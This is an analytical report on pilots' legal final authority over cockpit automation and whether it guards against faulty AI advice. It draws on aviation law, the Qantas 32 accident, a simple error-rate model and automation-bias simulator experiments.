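# Pilot Authority over Automation and the Limits of Human Final Decision as a Safeguard against Faulty AI Advice

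## The pilot's final authority and the two arguments about it

The pilot in command of an aircraft is legally responsible for the flight. On an airliner, this is normally the captain, even while the other pilot is flying. Aviation law gives the pilot in command final authority over the aircraft's operation, meaning the right to accept, reject or reverse what another person or a machine proposes. Having this right does not ensure that the pilot can use it in time.

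Airliners carry many decision aids, which inform, warn or advise pilots but leave the action to them. Developers now build some of these aids with machine learning. Any decision aid will sometimes produce a faulty recommendation, meaning one that would make the outcome worse if the pilot followed it. Pilots' associations argue that the pilot's final authority is the safeguard, since bad advice does no harm until a human acts on it. The opposing argument is that a pilot who is short of time and under stress may well act on bad advice without judging it independently, even with final authority, because the advice carries great weight and is hard to check.

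Most of the evidence on this question comes from conventional automation, whose rules engineers wrote by hand. Applying it to AI requires an inference that is safer for some findings than for others.

### What the law gives the pilot

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, sets out the international rules of the air in *Annex 2* (2024). These rules give the pilot in command "final authority as to the disposition of the aircraft while in command". The same chapter makes that pilot responsible for following the rules "whether manipulating the controls or not", but allows departures from them when "absolutely necessary in the interests of safety". The rules apply without exception over the high seas, but elsewhere the rules of the state below prevail if the two conflict.

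The American version, section 91.3 of Title 14 of the Code of Federal Regulations, makes the pilot in command "directly responsible for, and … the final authority as to," the operation of the aircraft. In an in-flight emergency that requires immediate action, the pilot may deviate from any rule in that part of the code as far as the emergency requires. The aviation authority can then ask for a written report.

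European law covers the pilot's authority in several texts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) No 923/2012* (2012) repeats ICAO's sentence on final authority word for word. The airline rules, *Commission Regulation (EU) No 965/2012* (2012), omit the word "final" from their article on the commander, their term for the pilot in command. The commander has authority "to give all commands and take any appropriate actions" to secure the safety of the aircraft and the people in it. In an emergency that calls for immediate decision, the commander must take "any action he/she considers necessary under the circumstances" and may deviate from rules, procedures and methods. The January 2020 version has the same wording as the 2012 original. The EU's basic aviation law, which the European Union Aviation Safety Agency publishes as *Essential requirements for air operations* (2018), contains the same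 authority and emergency duty. It adds an obligation to notify the local authority without delay when the emergency action breaks local regulations.

The thresholds differ slightly. The European airline rule, on its face, lets the commander judge what is necessary, while the phrases "absolutely necessary" and "to the extent required" leave room for someone to ask afterwards whether the necessity was real. The same European article also requires the commander to ensure that the crew follows the procedures and checklists in the operations manual, and this duty matters more for decision aids. If an airline's manual requires crews to follow a certain aid's advice, a commander who rejects that advice is departing from procedure and needs either the emergency clause or a good case under the general authority to secure safety.

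These clauses are mainly about people. The American airline rule in the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) gives the pilot in command "full control and authority in the operation of the aircraft, without limitation", but specifies that this authority is over other crew members and their duties. The only machine mentioned in Annex 2's rules on the pilot's responsibility is the airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS), which detects nearby aircraft through their transponders and can issue a "resolution advisory", an instruction such as to climb or descend. ICAO defines its output as "advice to the pilot". The pilot in command stays responsible for taking whatever action "will best avert collision", including manoeuvres based on the advisories.

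The law on command determines who decides and who is responsible for the decision. None of these clauses requires that the pilot be able to switch off a given function, or have the time and information to judge its recommendations. Certification rules govern the equipment.

*Roles and Responsibilities for Operational Control*, a white paper by Blanks, Cook and colleagues for the standards organisation ASTM, defines authority as the power to give orders or make decisions, responsibility as the duty to carry out an assigned task, and accountability as the obligation to answer for what was done. Blanks and colleagues read American law as giving the pilot in command alone, and not the airline, the power to depart from rules in a flight. They also distinguish control authority from command authority. Automation could take over every duty of the pilot who handles the controls, but a pilot in command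 would still have to account for the flight.

### Four things automation can do

The practical meaning of final authority depends on what the machine does. Some systems, such as fuel gauges and weather displays, are status displays, which show a condition and leave the pilot to draw a conclusion. The display or the pilot's conclusion may be wrong, but there is no proposal for the pilot to reject.

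Other systems, such as command displays and collision advisories, recommend what the pilot should do. Final authority fits these systems best, since nothing happens until the pilot moves the controls. The associations and their critics disagree mainly about these systems.

An autopilot acts unless someone stops it, and so does automatic trim, which adjusts the aircraft so that the pilot doesn't have to hold a steady force on the controls. Doing nothing therefore has the same effect as consenting. The pilot's authority over these systems is the power to take back control, which requires noticing that something is wrong, working out which system is causing it and disconnecting that system.

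Finally, software can limit what the pilot can do. Flight envelope protection stops the aircraft from exceeding set limits of angle, speed or load, even against the pilot's input. It depends on fly-by-wire, in which computers carry the pilot's inputs to the control surfaces. Blanks and colleagues listed fly-by-wire, autopilot and auto-trim as functions with limited authority of their own. Their examples of authority that the pilot can revoke in flight named the autopilot and auto-trim but not fly-by-wire. The pilot is still the final authority in law, but within a narrow region the software sets the position of the control surfaces.

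One aircraft contains all four kinds at once, so asking how automated an airliner is makes little sense. Kaliardos (2022), of the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), made this complaint about single scales of automation "levels" in *Enough Fluff*. When the FAA approves a design, its specialists examine the functions one by one, and there may be hundreds. They do not use such levels, because the levels hide the detail that matters. He preferred to ask both what the function is (gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action or carrying it out) and whether a human or a machine performs it. Even these categories can overlap. A cockpit alert always indicates that the pilot may need to act, and sometimes also which action to take, so it can recommend as well as inform. EASA has its own scale for AI, which sorts applications by how much the human still decides.

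Conventional cockpit software follows explicit rules, which engineers can write only if they understand the task well enough. Kaliardos contrasts this with machine learning, for which developers need enough data to train on. When a rule-based aid gives odd advice, an engineer can usually trace it to a rule or a bad sensor reading. A learned system has no such list of rules, and developers have to test it to find out how it behaves in situations unlike its training data.

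Kaliardos also argued that AI has not changed the basic principles of how people work with automation, and that writers are wrong to treat operator trust as a new problem. If he is right, older findings about when people check automation, when they defer to it, and how stress affects both should carry over fairly well to AI. Findings about the machines carry over less well, because the failure rate of a warning system with known rules, and how obvious its failures are to the pilot, are poor guides to how a machine-learning adviser will fail.

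### The case for the pilot's last word

The European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents airline pilots in Europe, sets out its argument in an August 2025 concept paper, *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*. The paper calls the pilot the "safety conscience" of air transport. Roughly, it argues that automated systems often fail in new or ambiguous situations, and that a trained pilot can interpret such situations, weigh safety against efficiency and adapt. The pilot therefore serves as a check on the automation, stepping in when it fails or behaves unpredictably. According to the ECA, the pilot must be independent of both the machine and the airline, which may have commercial reasons to continue a flight, for this check to work, and final legal authority protects that independence.

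This argument depends on the pilot and the software making different errors. The two together are safer than either alone if the pilot tends to be right where the software is wrong, but the pilot's check adds little if the pilot's opinion mostly copies the software's output.

The ECA's concept paper also credits pilots with more legal authority than the texts give them. The ECA says Annex 2 makes the pilot the final authority over all flight decisions, but ICAO's text covers only the disposition of the aircraft. The association cites section 91.3(a) of the American code for a power to break operational rules, but that power is in 91.3(b) and exists only in emergencies that require immediate action. For the commander's responsibility, it cites the European article on crew duties instead of the next article, which covers that responsibility. These mistakes don't undermine the main argument,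 but the power to set rules aside is narrower than the paper suggests.

*Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*, a joint position paper by the ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA), applies this principle to AI. It states that an AI system, whatever its capability, should "only present options to a pilot, never a fixed outcome". The pilot should be able to see how the system selected the options and how much confidence it assigns to each. The pilot then picks one, or none, and starts the action. The pilot must also be able to override any automation that takes its input from an AI system, which means rejecting or reversing what the automation advises or does.

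The two associations also consider "black box" systems, whose decisions nobody can trace, unsuitable for use on board, in air traffic control or in maintenance. That would exclude many current learned systems. They want investigators to be able to reconstruct reliably what a system showed the pilot at any moment, and they insist that AI meet the same certification standard as any other aircraft system.

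The joint paper's second argument is about fairness. As long as pilots must answer for the outcome of AI-assisted decisions, they should have control and understanding to match. Sharing decisions with a machine would also blur liability, and ECA and IFALPA expect that people would then make choices to shift blame rather than to get the best outcome. The fairness argument would hold even if pilots were mediocre at catching bad advice, but allocating blame fairly does not by itself prevent accidents.

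Both papers offer little evidence for the safety claim. Neither gives a figure for how often pilots catch faulty recommendations or reject good ones.

### The case that authority can outlast judgement

To override an aid, a pilot has to suspect that its advice is wrong, find other relevant information, trust that information more than the aid, and still have time to act on it. Final authority helps only at the end of this sequence, by removing the need to ask permission.

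People go wrong in the steps before the final decision. This problem is generally called automation bias, which means using automated cues instead of seeking and weighing information oneself. In *Automation*, a report to NASA on a series of experiments, Skitka described two kinds of error that can result. A commission error is following a faulty recommendation although other available information contradicts it. An omission error is missing a problem because the automation did not report it. Final authority does not help against omission errors, because the pilot has no advice to reject.

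Skitka considered two explanations for commission errors. People may cut the analysis short and act without looking at the other instruments, or they may look, see that the instruments contradict the computer, and give them less weight than its message. The remedies differ, because a pilot who never looks needs time or a prompt to check, while one who looks and defers anyway needs a reason to doubt the aid. Her subjects were students doing a simplified flight task, and most followed faulty directives more than half the time, although she had told them that the gauges, unlike the aid, were always accurate.

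Stress plausibly makes the first failure more likely. An engine fire or a cockpit full of alarms takes up attention the crew would need to look for other evidence, and accepting a recommendation lets them stop looking. Other factors affect how much weight they give the advice. An aid that has been right for years has earned some deference, and the airline may instruct crews in its manual to follow it. Captains also have a later inquiry to consider, where one who rejected correct advice has to defend a personal judgement, while one who followed faulty advice can blame the machine. The ECA itself lists fear of legal consequences among the things that can keep pilots from acting in ambiguous situations.

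The two sides are closer than this suggests. ECA and IFALPA warn in their paper that over-reliance can lead pilots to neglect their senses, "which can be dangerous in critical situations". They add that overconfidence can reduce vigilance and that blind faith in AI would itself be a hazard. They also note that an AI system operating outside the conditions it was designed for may stop responding, or may make up a solution without any sign that it has done so. They propose calibrated trust, meaning reliance in proportion to what the system can do, and hope to achieve it through transparency, certification and training.

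The design they ask for may not produce it. A list of options forces the pilot to choose, but a tired crew may treat a list whose first item is marked with 95 per cent confidence much like a single instruction. The confidence figure also comes from the system whose reliability is in question, and it is least trustworthy in the unfamiliar situations where the pilot needs it most. A list of options is no use for a collision warning that leaves the pilot seconds to respond.

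Both sides accept that pilots sometimes defer too much to automation and sometimes prevent accidents by stepping in. They disagree about how often each happens and how much harm pilots do when they override correct advice.

### A simple model of the pilot's check

A small calculation shows how these quantities interact. It is an illustration with invented numbers, and it estimates no real aid or crew.

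Let an aid give a faulty recommendation with probability *p*. When the recommendation is faulty, the pilot catches and rejects it with probability *d*. When it is right, the pilot rejects it anyway with probability *f*; this is a wrong override. If the pilot simply did as the aid advised, the error rate would be *p*. With the pilot checking, there are two ways to end in error. Either the advice is faulty and the pilot misses it, which has probability *p*(1 − *d*), or the advice is right and the pilot overrides it, which has probability (1 − *p*)*f*. The error rate with the check is therefore

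*p*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *p*)*f*.

This is lower than *p* only if

*pd* > (1 − *p*)*f*,

that is, if the pilot removes more errors than he or she adds. Three examples follow, all with *f* = 0.005, or one wrong override in every 200 correct recommendations.

| *p* | *d* | Error rate, aid alone | Error rate with pilot's check | Errors per 10,000 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.02 | 0.0129 | 200 fall to 129 |
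| 0.02 | 0.2 | 0.02 | 0.0209 | 200 rise to 209 |
| 0.001 | 0.6 | 0.001 | 0.0054 | 10 rise to 54 |

In the first case, the aid gives 200 faulty recommendations in 10,000. The pilot catches 120 of them, misses 80 and wrongly overrides 49 of the 9,800 good ones, so the check reduces errors by about a third. In the second case, the pilot is less alert or under more stress and catches only 40. That is fewer than the 49 wrong overrides, so the flight would be slightly safer without the check. The check breaks even for this aid when the pilot catches 49 of the 200 faulty recommendations, a *d* of 0.245.

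The third pilot is as vigilant as the first, but the aid is twenty times better. Only ten recommendations are faulty, and the pilot catches six of them but also rejects about fifty good ones. With *f* at 0.005, even a pilot who caught every fault would add more errors than he or she removed once the aid's error rate fell below about 0.005. To make the check worthwhile at *p* = 0.001 and *d* = 0.6, the pilot would have to wrongly override fewer than one in about 1,660 good recommendations.

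These results depend on three assumptions. The first, that all errors do equal harm, is often false. Rejecting a sound suggestion to divert may use some extra fuel, while accepting a bad one may put the aircraft on a runway too short for it. If following faulty advice is more than about 8.3 times as harmful as a wrong override, the check in the third example becomes worthwhile again. For a collision warning, a wrong override could be the more harmful error, because ignoring a correct warning may be fatal.

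The model also assumes that every override reverses the outcome. In practice, a pilot who rejects bad advice may choose something equally bad, so the effective *d* is smaller than the rate of catching faults. A pilot who rejects good advice may choose an alternative that works just as well, so the effective *f* is smaller too.

The third assumption, that *d* does not depend on the aid, is the least believable. A pilot who has seldom seen an aid fail has little reason to look for failures, and the fluent output of a learned system may make them harder to spot. Suppose engineers halve an aid's error rate from 0.02 to 0.01, but pilots relax in response and *d* drops from 0.6 to 0.2. The combined error rate is then 0.01295, slightly higher than the 0.0129 before the change. Wrong overrides might also become rarer, since a pilot who trusts the aid more will reject less of its advice, right or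 wrong, and that would restore some of the improvement.

An average *p* also obscures the cases that the pilots' associations care about most. An aid that is wrong once in a thousand recommendations overall may be wrong one time in five when several systems have failed together and the situation resembles nothing in its design or training data. At *p* = 0.2 and the same *f*, a pilot needs to catch only one faulty recommendation in fifty to break even. Stress could therefore lower *d* a great deal in these cases before the check became useless, provided it did not also make the crew reject much more correct advice.

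## Qantas 32: a crew that declined some of the computer's instructions

Qantas flight 32, an Airbus A380, left Singapore for Sydney on 4 November 2010 with 469 people on board. About four minutes after take-off, a turbine disc in the inner left engine burst. Fragments tore through the left wing and belly, and many systems failed at once. The crew landed back at Singapore less than two hours later, and nobody on board was hurt.

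According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight uncontained engine failure Airbus A380-842, VH-OQA* (2013), the crew questioned the computer, decided that it was probably working, and followed its procedures, but declined to transfer more fuel. Supporters of human pilots often cite this flight, but they usually say that the crew ignored a malfunctioning computer.

### What failed and what the crew did

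The debris damaged about 650 wires in two bundles. One ran along the front of the left wing, and the other, in the belly, held backup wires for some of the same systems. The aircraft lost one of its hydraulic systems, the generators on two engines, automatic thrust control, part of its braking, and the slats on the front of the wings that help it fly slowly. Fuel leaked from the left wing, many fuel valves and pumps stopped working, and the crew could not dump fuel to lighten the aircraft for landing.

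On an Airbus, the electronic centralised aircraft monitor (ECAM) detects such faults, ranks them by urgency and displays a procedure for each, which the crew carries out line by line. It is therefore both a status display and a command display. In *The Contributions of Human Operators to Safety and Risk Mitigation*, a study for the FAA, Sarter, Panesar and Bhardwaj (2023) report 137 alerts displayed on Qantas 32 and another 37 not displayed. The captain flew, mostly on autopilot, while the first officer worked through the procedures. The crew asked air traffic control for about 30 minutes in a holding pattern but needed about 50 to finish the initial procedures.

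About nine minutes after the first message, the crew began to doubt the ECAM. It showed a problem with the yellow hydraulic system, which gets its power from the two engines on the right wing, although all the damage seemed to be on the left. The pilots opened the engine and hydraulic status pages, discussed what they saw, and concluded that the ECAM was probably working. They then carried out the procedures as displayed. Airbus later told the ATSB that every message shown to the crew matched a real condition of the aircraft, so dismissing the hydraulic message would have been a mistake.

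The crew was more cautious about fuel. The pilots began a fuel transfer as part of the engine-failure procedure, but when more fuel messages came up, they decided against further transfers because they were unsure whether the fuel system was intact. They also had evidence from outside the ECAM. The second officer had gone into the cabin, where a Qantas pilot travelling as a passenger pointed out the leak on the seat-back screen, which showed the tail camera's view. The second officer then looked through the windows and saw a trail of fuel about half a metre wide. Sarter and colleagues say the crew stopped transferring fuel because of what he saw.

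Pumping good fuel into a leaking tank would have wasted it. But the ATSB made no finding on whether the transfers would have done harm, so the crew's refusal was sensible but isn't a proven case of pilots catching faulty advice. Refusing also had little downside, because in a simulator session after the accident, pilots could control the aircraft at every fuel imbalance they tried, with only a minor effect on handling.

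The popular version appears in Communications of the ACM's *Can AI Replace Copilots on Passenger Jets?*, which says that sensor readings "became garbage" and that the crew had to ignore senseless or dangerous messages, such as advice to move fuel into damaged tanks. Airbus's assessment contradicts the claim that the readings were garbage. Some of the advice may still have been dangerous, because a message can correctly report a fuel imbalance but give a standard remedy that is wrong for an aircraft with a hole in its tank.

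The crew also had trouble with a program for calculating the landing distance. The extra pilots on the flight deck entered nine failed systems and the aircraft's maximum landing weight, although the aircraft was about 41 tonnes heavier. The program gave no result because the distance it calculated was longer than the runway. At or below the maximum landing weight, it applied a safety margin once for each of the nine failed systems, but above that weight it applied the margin only once in total. When the pilots entered the true weight, the program predicted that the aircraft would stop with 100 metres to spare. They accepted this answer, and the aircraft stopped about 150 metres from the end of the runway. The ATSB classed the calculation method as a safety issue, and Airbus changed it.

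On the approach, the captain twice heard a warning that the aircraft was low on energy, and he added thrust both times. The ATSB found that both warnings were genuine. He had not begun to ignore alarms in general, even after hundreds of lines of procedure and an hour of doubt about the fuel system.

The evidence for the crew's reasoning is weaker than for its actions. The cockpit voice recorder kept only the last two hours of sound, so recording during the long period on the ground after landing overwrote the part that covered the ECAM work. The ATSB reconstructed that part from aircraft data and the pilots' recollections. The captain's website, QF32 (2013), says the ATSB's report covers what the pilots did but not why or how, and refers readers to his book.

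### The conditions that let authority work

The crew had time because the aircraft remained controllable, the autopilot still worked, there was plenty of fuel despite the leak, and the weather was clear with light winds. The pilots considered returning immediately but chose to hold, and they kept reviewing that choice. With less fuel or a spreading fire, they would have had to decide whether to act on the messages without spending eight minutes on the fuel display, as they did at one point.

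Five pilots were on the flight deck: the normal crew of a captain, a first officer and a relief second officer, plus a check captain in training and his supervisor. Together they had more than 72,000 flying hours, about 5,000 of them on the A380, though the captain had only 570 hours on the type. The extra pilots could inspect the wing and do the landing calculations while the captain flew and the first officer handled the ECAM.

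Simulator research suggests that crew size matters even without an explosion. Sarter and colleagues cite an experiment by Etherington and colleagues (2017) in which the airspeed readings became unreliable. Two-pilot crews noticed the light warning of a disagreement before a more obvious alarm sounded in 67 per cent of cases, against 56 per cent for reduced crews and 33 per cent for single pilots. Even the two-pilot crews missed the early sign a third of the time. Manufacturers and airlines have considered leaving one pilot at the controls during cruise while the other rests. EASA concluded in June 2025, according to Communications of the ACM, that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that this was as safe as flying with two.

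The pilots knew the systems well enough to have reason to doubt the hydraulic message, and they could check it against separate status pages. If a machine-learning aid took in the raw readings and displayed only a recommendation, a pilot with the same knowledge would have less to check it against.

The ECAM's advice had no effect until a human acted on it, but several other systems operated without human action. One monitoring circuit wrongly registered an open electrical switch as closed, which kept part of the power supply from coming back. After landing, the captain had the legal right to shut down the outer left engine but no means of doing so, because debris had cut the wiring to its controls. The crew tried the master switch, the fire button and the extinguishers, and maintenance staff tried other methods. Firefighters finally stopped the engine with foam about three hours after touchdown.

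### Is Qantas 32 typical?

The FAA study by Sarter and colleagues includes Qantas 32 among fourteen accidents and incidents between 1988 and 2018 in which the crew prevented a worse outcome. The researchers looked for such events mainly in the FAA's "Lessons Learned" database and among the winners of airmanship awards from the Air Line Pilots Association, an American pilots' union. They read investigation reports, articles and interviews, and sorted the pilots' actions into three levels. Skill-based actions are practised routines such as flying by hand, rule-based actions apply a known procedure, and knowledge-based actions solve a problem that no procedure covers. Two researchers checked each other's sorting. The study also included a review of 92 publications on what pilots contribute to safety.

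Sarter and colleagues found that crews had helped in two main ways beyond routine flying and following checklists. Some adapted a procedure to unusual circumstances, and the researchers put the Qantas 32 decision on fuel transfer in this group. Others invented a solution, as on United Airlines flight 232 in 1989, when a DC-10 lost all its hydraulics and the pilots steered by varying the thrust of the two remaining engines. The aircraft broke up on landing, but 185 of the 296 people on board survived. Simulator trials later showed that pilots could not reliably land an aircraft in that condition.

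Extra pilots helped in half of the fourteen cases, so Qantas 32 was not unusual in this group. However, the researchers chose the cases for their good outcomes and deliberately left the crews' errors out of the analysis. This is a reasonable way to learn what good crews do, but not to estimate how often crews do it.

Air Transat flight 236, another of the fourteen, shows how much this method can leave out. In 2001, a fuel line broke on the Airbus A330's right engine over the Atlantic. The crew received a fuel imbalance warning and pumped fuel from the good side to the leaking side, where it drained away. Both engines eventually stopped, and the captain glided for 19 minutes to a runway in the Azores. The study rightly credits him for the glide but leaves out the fuel transfer, the same kind of transfer that the Qantas 32 crew later refused to continue.

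For ordinary flights, the study relies on data from other sources. In observations and interviews by American Airlines' flight safety department (2021), 42 per cent of flights required pilots to adapt standard rules or procedures. The causes included weather and air traffic control as well as mechanical and automation problems, so the figure is not a rate of malfunctions. The study also cites Stewart and colleagues (2018), who found that only 12 per cent of flights on certain arrival routes fully kept to the published course and height. Controllers ask for many of these deviations, which mostly show that procedures rarely match the conditions on a given day exactly.

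According to a white paper on Cleared to Dream, an ALPA website, pilots step in to manage aircraft malfunctions on 20 per cent of normal flights. This is the figure that comes closest to a malfunction rate. The data come from line operations safety audits, in which trained observers ride in the cockpit and record what happens. This is much better than collecting accidents because the observers do not know in advance how the flight will turn out, though crews may be more careful when watched.

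### The successes that go uncounted

Pilots' associations can fairly object that accident statistics are biased against pilots. Investigators write hundreds of pages when a crew fails, but often nobody writes anything when a crew notices a bad reading and corrects it. A NASA team makes this point in ALPA's *The Important Data You Don't See* (2024) and argues that airline pilots spend the vast majority of their time on actions that produce safe outcomes or prevent bad ones.

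The objection is right about the bias, but the 20 per cent figure does not measure its size. At that rate, a million flights would include 200,000 with a malfunction. If one malfunction in a thousand would have caused an accident without the crew's action, the pilots prevented 200 accidents. If it was one in a million, they prevented one accident in every five million flights. According to the white paper, these malfunctions rarely lead to more than a maintenance report, and the pilots deserve the credit. That may be true, but the outcomes would look the same if most of the faults were minor.

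Some failures also go uncounted, because a crew may reject correct advice and still land safely, or follow bad advice that happens to do no harm. Better records of normal flights would reveal these cases along with the successful interventions, and might raise estimates of both how often crews wrongly override the computer and how often they catch its errors.

### Handling a malfunction is not catching bad advice

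Critics of the pilots' argument object that most of the interventions in this evidence are responses to broken equipment, often with correct guidance from the aircraft. Twelve of the fourteen cases in the FAA study began with a physical problem such as a burst engine, contaminated fuel or a torn fuselage. The other two, Qantas 72 and ExpressJet 4291, began with false or missing data. Handling an engine fire well shows skill and calm, but it does not show that the pilot would notice a plausible but wrong recommendation.

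Two other crews caught a computer fault because they had a second source of information that disagreed with the first, as the Qantas 32 crew did when the second officer looked at the wing. In 2017 an engine broke apart on Air France flight 066, an A380. The flight management computer calculated an altitude at which the aircraft should have been able to hold its speed, but did not allow for the extra drag from the wreckage. The captain saw that the speed would not hold and descended in steps to about 7,500 feet below the recommended altitude. On ExpressJet 4291 in 2015, both air data computers failed at night in bad weather, and the crew asked air traffic control to read out the aircraft's ground speed and altitude.

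The FAA study also describes a crew whose main source of information was wrong. In 2005 mechanics fitted a Tuninter ATR 72 with fuel gauges made for a smaller model, and the gauges showed enough fuel even after the aircraft had used it all. The pilots did not discover the mistake before both engines stopped. They ditched in the sea off Sicily, and 16 of the 39 people on board died. The pilots' failure to notice the wrong gauges was an omission error, which final authority cannot prevent.

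Crews can also be wrong when they form their own view. ATSB's *Diversion due to fuel imbalance and engine shutdown* (2024) describes a Qantas Boeing 737 that gave a fuel imbalance alert while flying from Perth to Adelaide on 25 October 2021. A valve left open after a fuel transfer on the ground had caused the imbalance, but the crew diagnosed a leak and shut down an engine that had nothing wrong with it.

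Earlier that year, the pilots of a Qantas A330 cruising at about 40,000 feet received a warning that the cabin air pressure was too low. The ATSB found that they delayed putting on their oxygen masks, partly because a known design limitation gave them conflicting information. According to Australian Aviation, they waited seven minutes because another display showed the pressurisation system working normally and they consulted the manual. The Qantas 32 crew had also responded to the hydraulic message by comparing displays and discussing it. The delay did no harm in the A380, but lack of oxygen can impair the judgement pilots need to resolve such a conflict.

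## Simulator tests of false alarms and wrong instructions

Accident records don't show how often pilots follow bad advice. In a simulator, researchers can introduce a faulty recommendation, keep the other instruments correct and count how many participants follow it. The American psychologists Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka ran the best-known experiments of this kind in the 1990s. They tested professional pilots and students, using only conventional automated decision aids.

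### A false engine-fire message

In an experiment that Mosier, Skitka and two colleagues published in 1998, professional pilots flew a simulator with displays much like those of a Boeing 747-400. At one point the engine indicating and crew-alerting system (EICAS), Boeing's counterpart to the ECAM on Qantas 32, displayed a false engine fire message that no other cockpit indicator supported. Mosier, Fischer and colleagues (2017), in *Autonomous, Context-Sensitive, Task Management Systems and Decision Support Tools I*, report that every pilot shut down the engine, which was working normally.

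Aviation Today described the experiment in 2000 and wrote "virtually all" pilots rather than every pilot. It also reported that the experimenters had reminded the pilots before the flights that five other indications of an engine fire were available. On a questionnaire afterwards, the same pilots answered that an EICAS message alone was not enough to diagnose a fire, and that without other signs, leaving the engine running would be safer.

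When the pilots explained their decisions, they tended to remember other signs of fire that had never appeared. The researchers called this "phantom memory". It may explain how pilots could break a rule they endorsed, since they remembered following it. They may have misread the instruments at the time, or their memories may have filled in the missing evidence later. A crew's honest account of what it checked can therefore be wrong. This matters for investigations that rely on recollection, as the ATSB's investigation of Qantas 32 partly did.

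The pilots themselves said that leaving the engine running would be safer, and their false memories suggest that they thought they had confirmed the fire. This weakens the case for defending the shutdowns as a precaution, even though ignoring a real fire can be fatal and an airliner can normally keep flying with one engine off. In the error model from the start of this report, the pilots' catch rate *d* was zero or close to it. This rate applies only to one message of the most urgent kind, which pilots train to act on quickly. They would probably be more suspicious of a suggestion to change altitude.

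Aviation Today also mentions a separate study of checklists, in which 25 per cent of pilots with traditional paper checklists shut down an engine, compared with 75 per cent of crews whose equipment sensed the aircraft's condition automatically. A paper checklist makes the crew look up each condition, so the pilots may have come across the contradictory evidence while going through the list.

In the 1998 experiment, pilots who felt more accountable for how they used the automation, and more need to justify that use, were more likely to check the automation against other cues and made fewer errors. However, the experimenters had tried to make some pilots feel accountable, and this had no significant effect on performance. The link with felt accountability came from an analysis they did afterwards, so it may only mean that careful pilots also tend to feel accountable.

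This weakens any argument that legal responsibility alone keeps pilots critical of automation. Every pilot in command has the same legal responsibility, but these pilots differed in how strongly they felt it. Mosier and colleagues still recommend accountability as a remedy, because in research on other biases people looked at more information when they knew beforehand that they would have to explain how they reached a decision.

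### Students with an imperfect monitoring aid

Skitka's NASA report gives error rates over many events. In its first study, 80 students each flew eight simulated flights lasting just over eight minutes. They used a joystick to keep a symbol on a moving target, and pressed buttons whenever their aircraft passed a waypoint on a map or a gauge went into the red. Half the students had an automated aid that announced these events and displayed what to do.

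Over 100 events, the aid failed to report six and gave a wrong directive for another six, so it was 94 per cent reliable on each count and 88 per cent overall. The students knew that it could fail in both ways. They could check a directive at a glance, because the gauges and the map were on the same screen and were always right.

The students followed an average of 3.92 of the six wrong directives. Of the 39 students in this analysis, nine followed all six and one followed none. Students with the aid also missed an average of 2.44 of the six events that it did not report, compared with 0.18 for students without it.

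A later passage in the report says that students with the aid were 65 per cent accurate on the unreported events, but missing 2.44 of six means an accuracy of 59 per cent. The 2.44 figure is correct, because the scores add up to the reported total only if the students missed that many events. The report seems to have used the commission error rate in the wrong place, since Aviation Today's summary of the journal version, *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), gives 41 per cent omission errors and 65 per cent commission errors.

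| Events | Correct with aid | Correct without aid |
|---|---|---|
| 88 that the aid handled correctly | 83.03 | 71.85 |
| 6 that the aid did not report | 3.56 | 5.82 |
| 6 with a wrong directive | 2.08 | about 6 |
| All 100 | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The "about 6" is the total minus the other scores. Students without the aid probably got full marks on those events because they had no wrong directive to follow.

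Over the whole session, students thus did better with the aid, handling about 11 more events correctly when it worked and about six fewer when it failed. According to the abstract of the journal article, participants without automation "out-performed" those with it, but this is true only of the events on which the aid failed. Whether a pilot would also be safer with the aid depends on how much harm the six additional errors would do compared with the harm prevented by avoiding the other 11.

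These numbers fit the error model fairly well. The aid gave 94 directives, of which six were wrong, so *p* was about 0.064. The students rejected 2.08 of the six, so *d* was about 0.35. They also failed to respond correctly to 4.97 of the 88 correct directives, or 5.6 per cent. Some of these failures must have been slow reactions or slips of the finger, so the rate of wrong overrides, *f*, was probably lower. The students' checking did more good than harm only if *f* was below 2.4 per cent, or one in 42, which means that fewer than about two in five of the failures were genuine overrides.

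A machine that carried out all the aid's directives would have handled 88 events correctly, almost as many as the students' 88.67. The students made up for their lost responses mainly by noticing 3.56 events that the aid had not reported. They noticed these because they were still watching the gauges, not because they had final authority.

The students followed the aid even though they underestimated its accuracy. On average, they guessed that its directives were right about 82 per cent of the time, when the true figure was 94 per cent. Those who thought it gave more wrong directives made fewer commission errors, with a correlation of −0.44. (The report's prose states the reverse, that those who trusted the aid most made the fewest errors.) Students who agreed that the aid let them off-load responsibility for the tasks made more commission errors, with a stronger correlation of 0.66. The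 direction of cause is uncertain, because students who checked more would also have found more faults.

Students are a poor substitute for airline crews, who learn to compare instruments and face real consequences. These students had two five-minute practice runs and nothing at stake. Yet the professionals in the fire experiment, who knew which other indications to look for, did no better.

The aid's fault rate is a more serious problem for applying the result to aircraft. The aid failed twelve times in about 67 minutes of flying, far more often than a crew would expect from certified equipment. Frequent failures give people a reason to check, so *d* could be lower with a more reliable aid. If *d* stayed at 0.35 but only one directive in a thousand were wrong, the check would help only if pilots wrongly overrode fewer than one in about 2,900 correct directives, again assuming that both errors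 do equal harm.

### A second person, prompts and training

In her second study, Skitka tried several remedies on 144 students, 48 of whom worked alone and 96 in pairs. In each pair, one student flew and pressed the buttons, while the other helped monitor the display and did multiplication problems that stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The aid again missed six events and gave six wrong directives.

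Some students were told that they could check the aid's directives, and others were told that they must. A third group was also told to check, and learned that people tend to rely too much on such aids and how omission and commission errors happen. Half of all the students saw the word "Verify" with every directive.

Neither a second person nor the "Verify" prompt significantly reduced commission errors. Students who were required to verify directives followed an average of 3.31 wrong ones, compared with 3.84 for students who could choose whether to verify, which was not a significant difference. Those who learned about the bias followed 2.59. None of the remedies affected omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. The published version by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick has the same pattern.

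The training raised *d* from 0.36 to 0.57. For an aid with *p* = 0.02 and pilots with *f* = 0.005, that would cut errors from 177 to 135 per 10,000 recommendations, if the pilots did not also start rejecting more good advice. The trained students still followed more than two in five of the wrong directives. They had also heard about the error just before the test. A pilot might meet a faulty recommendation months after the course, when the warning may have faded.

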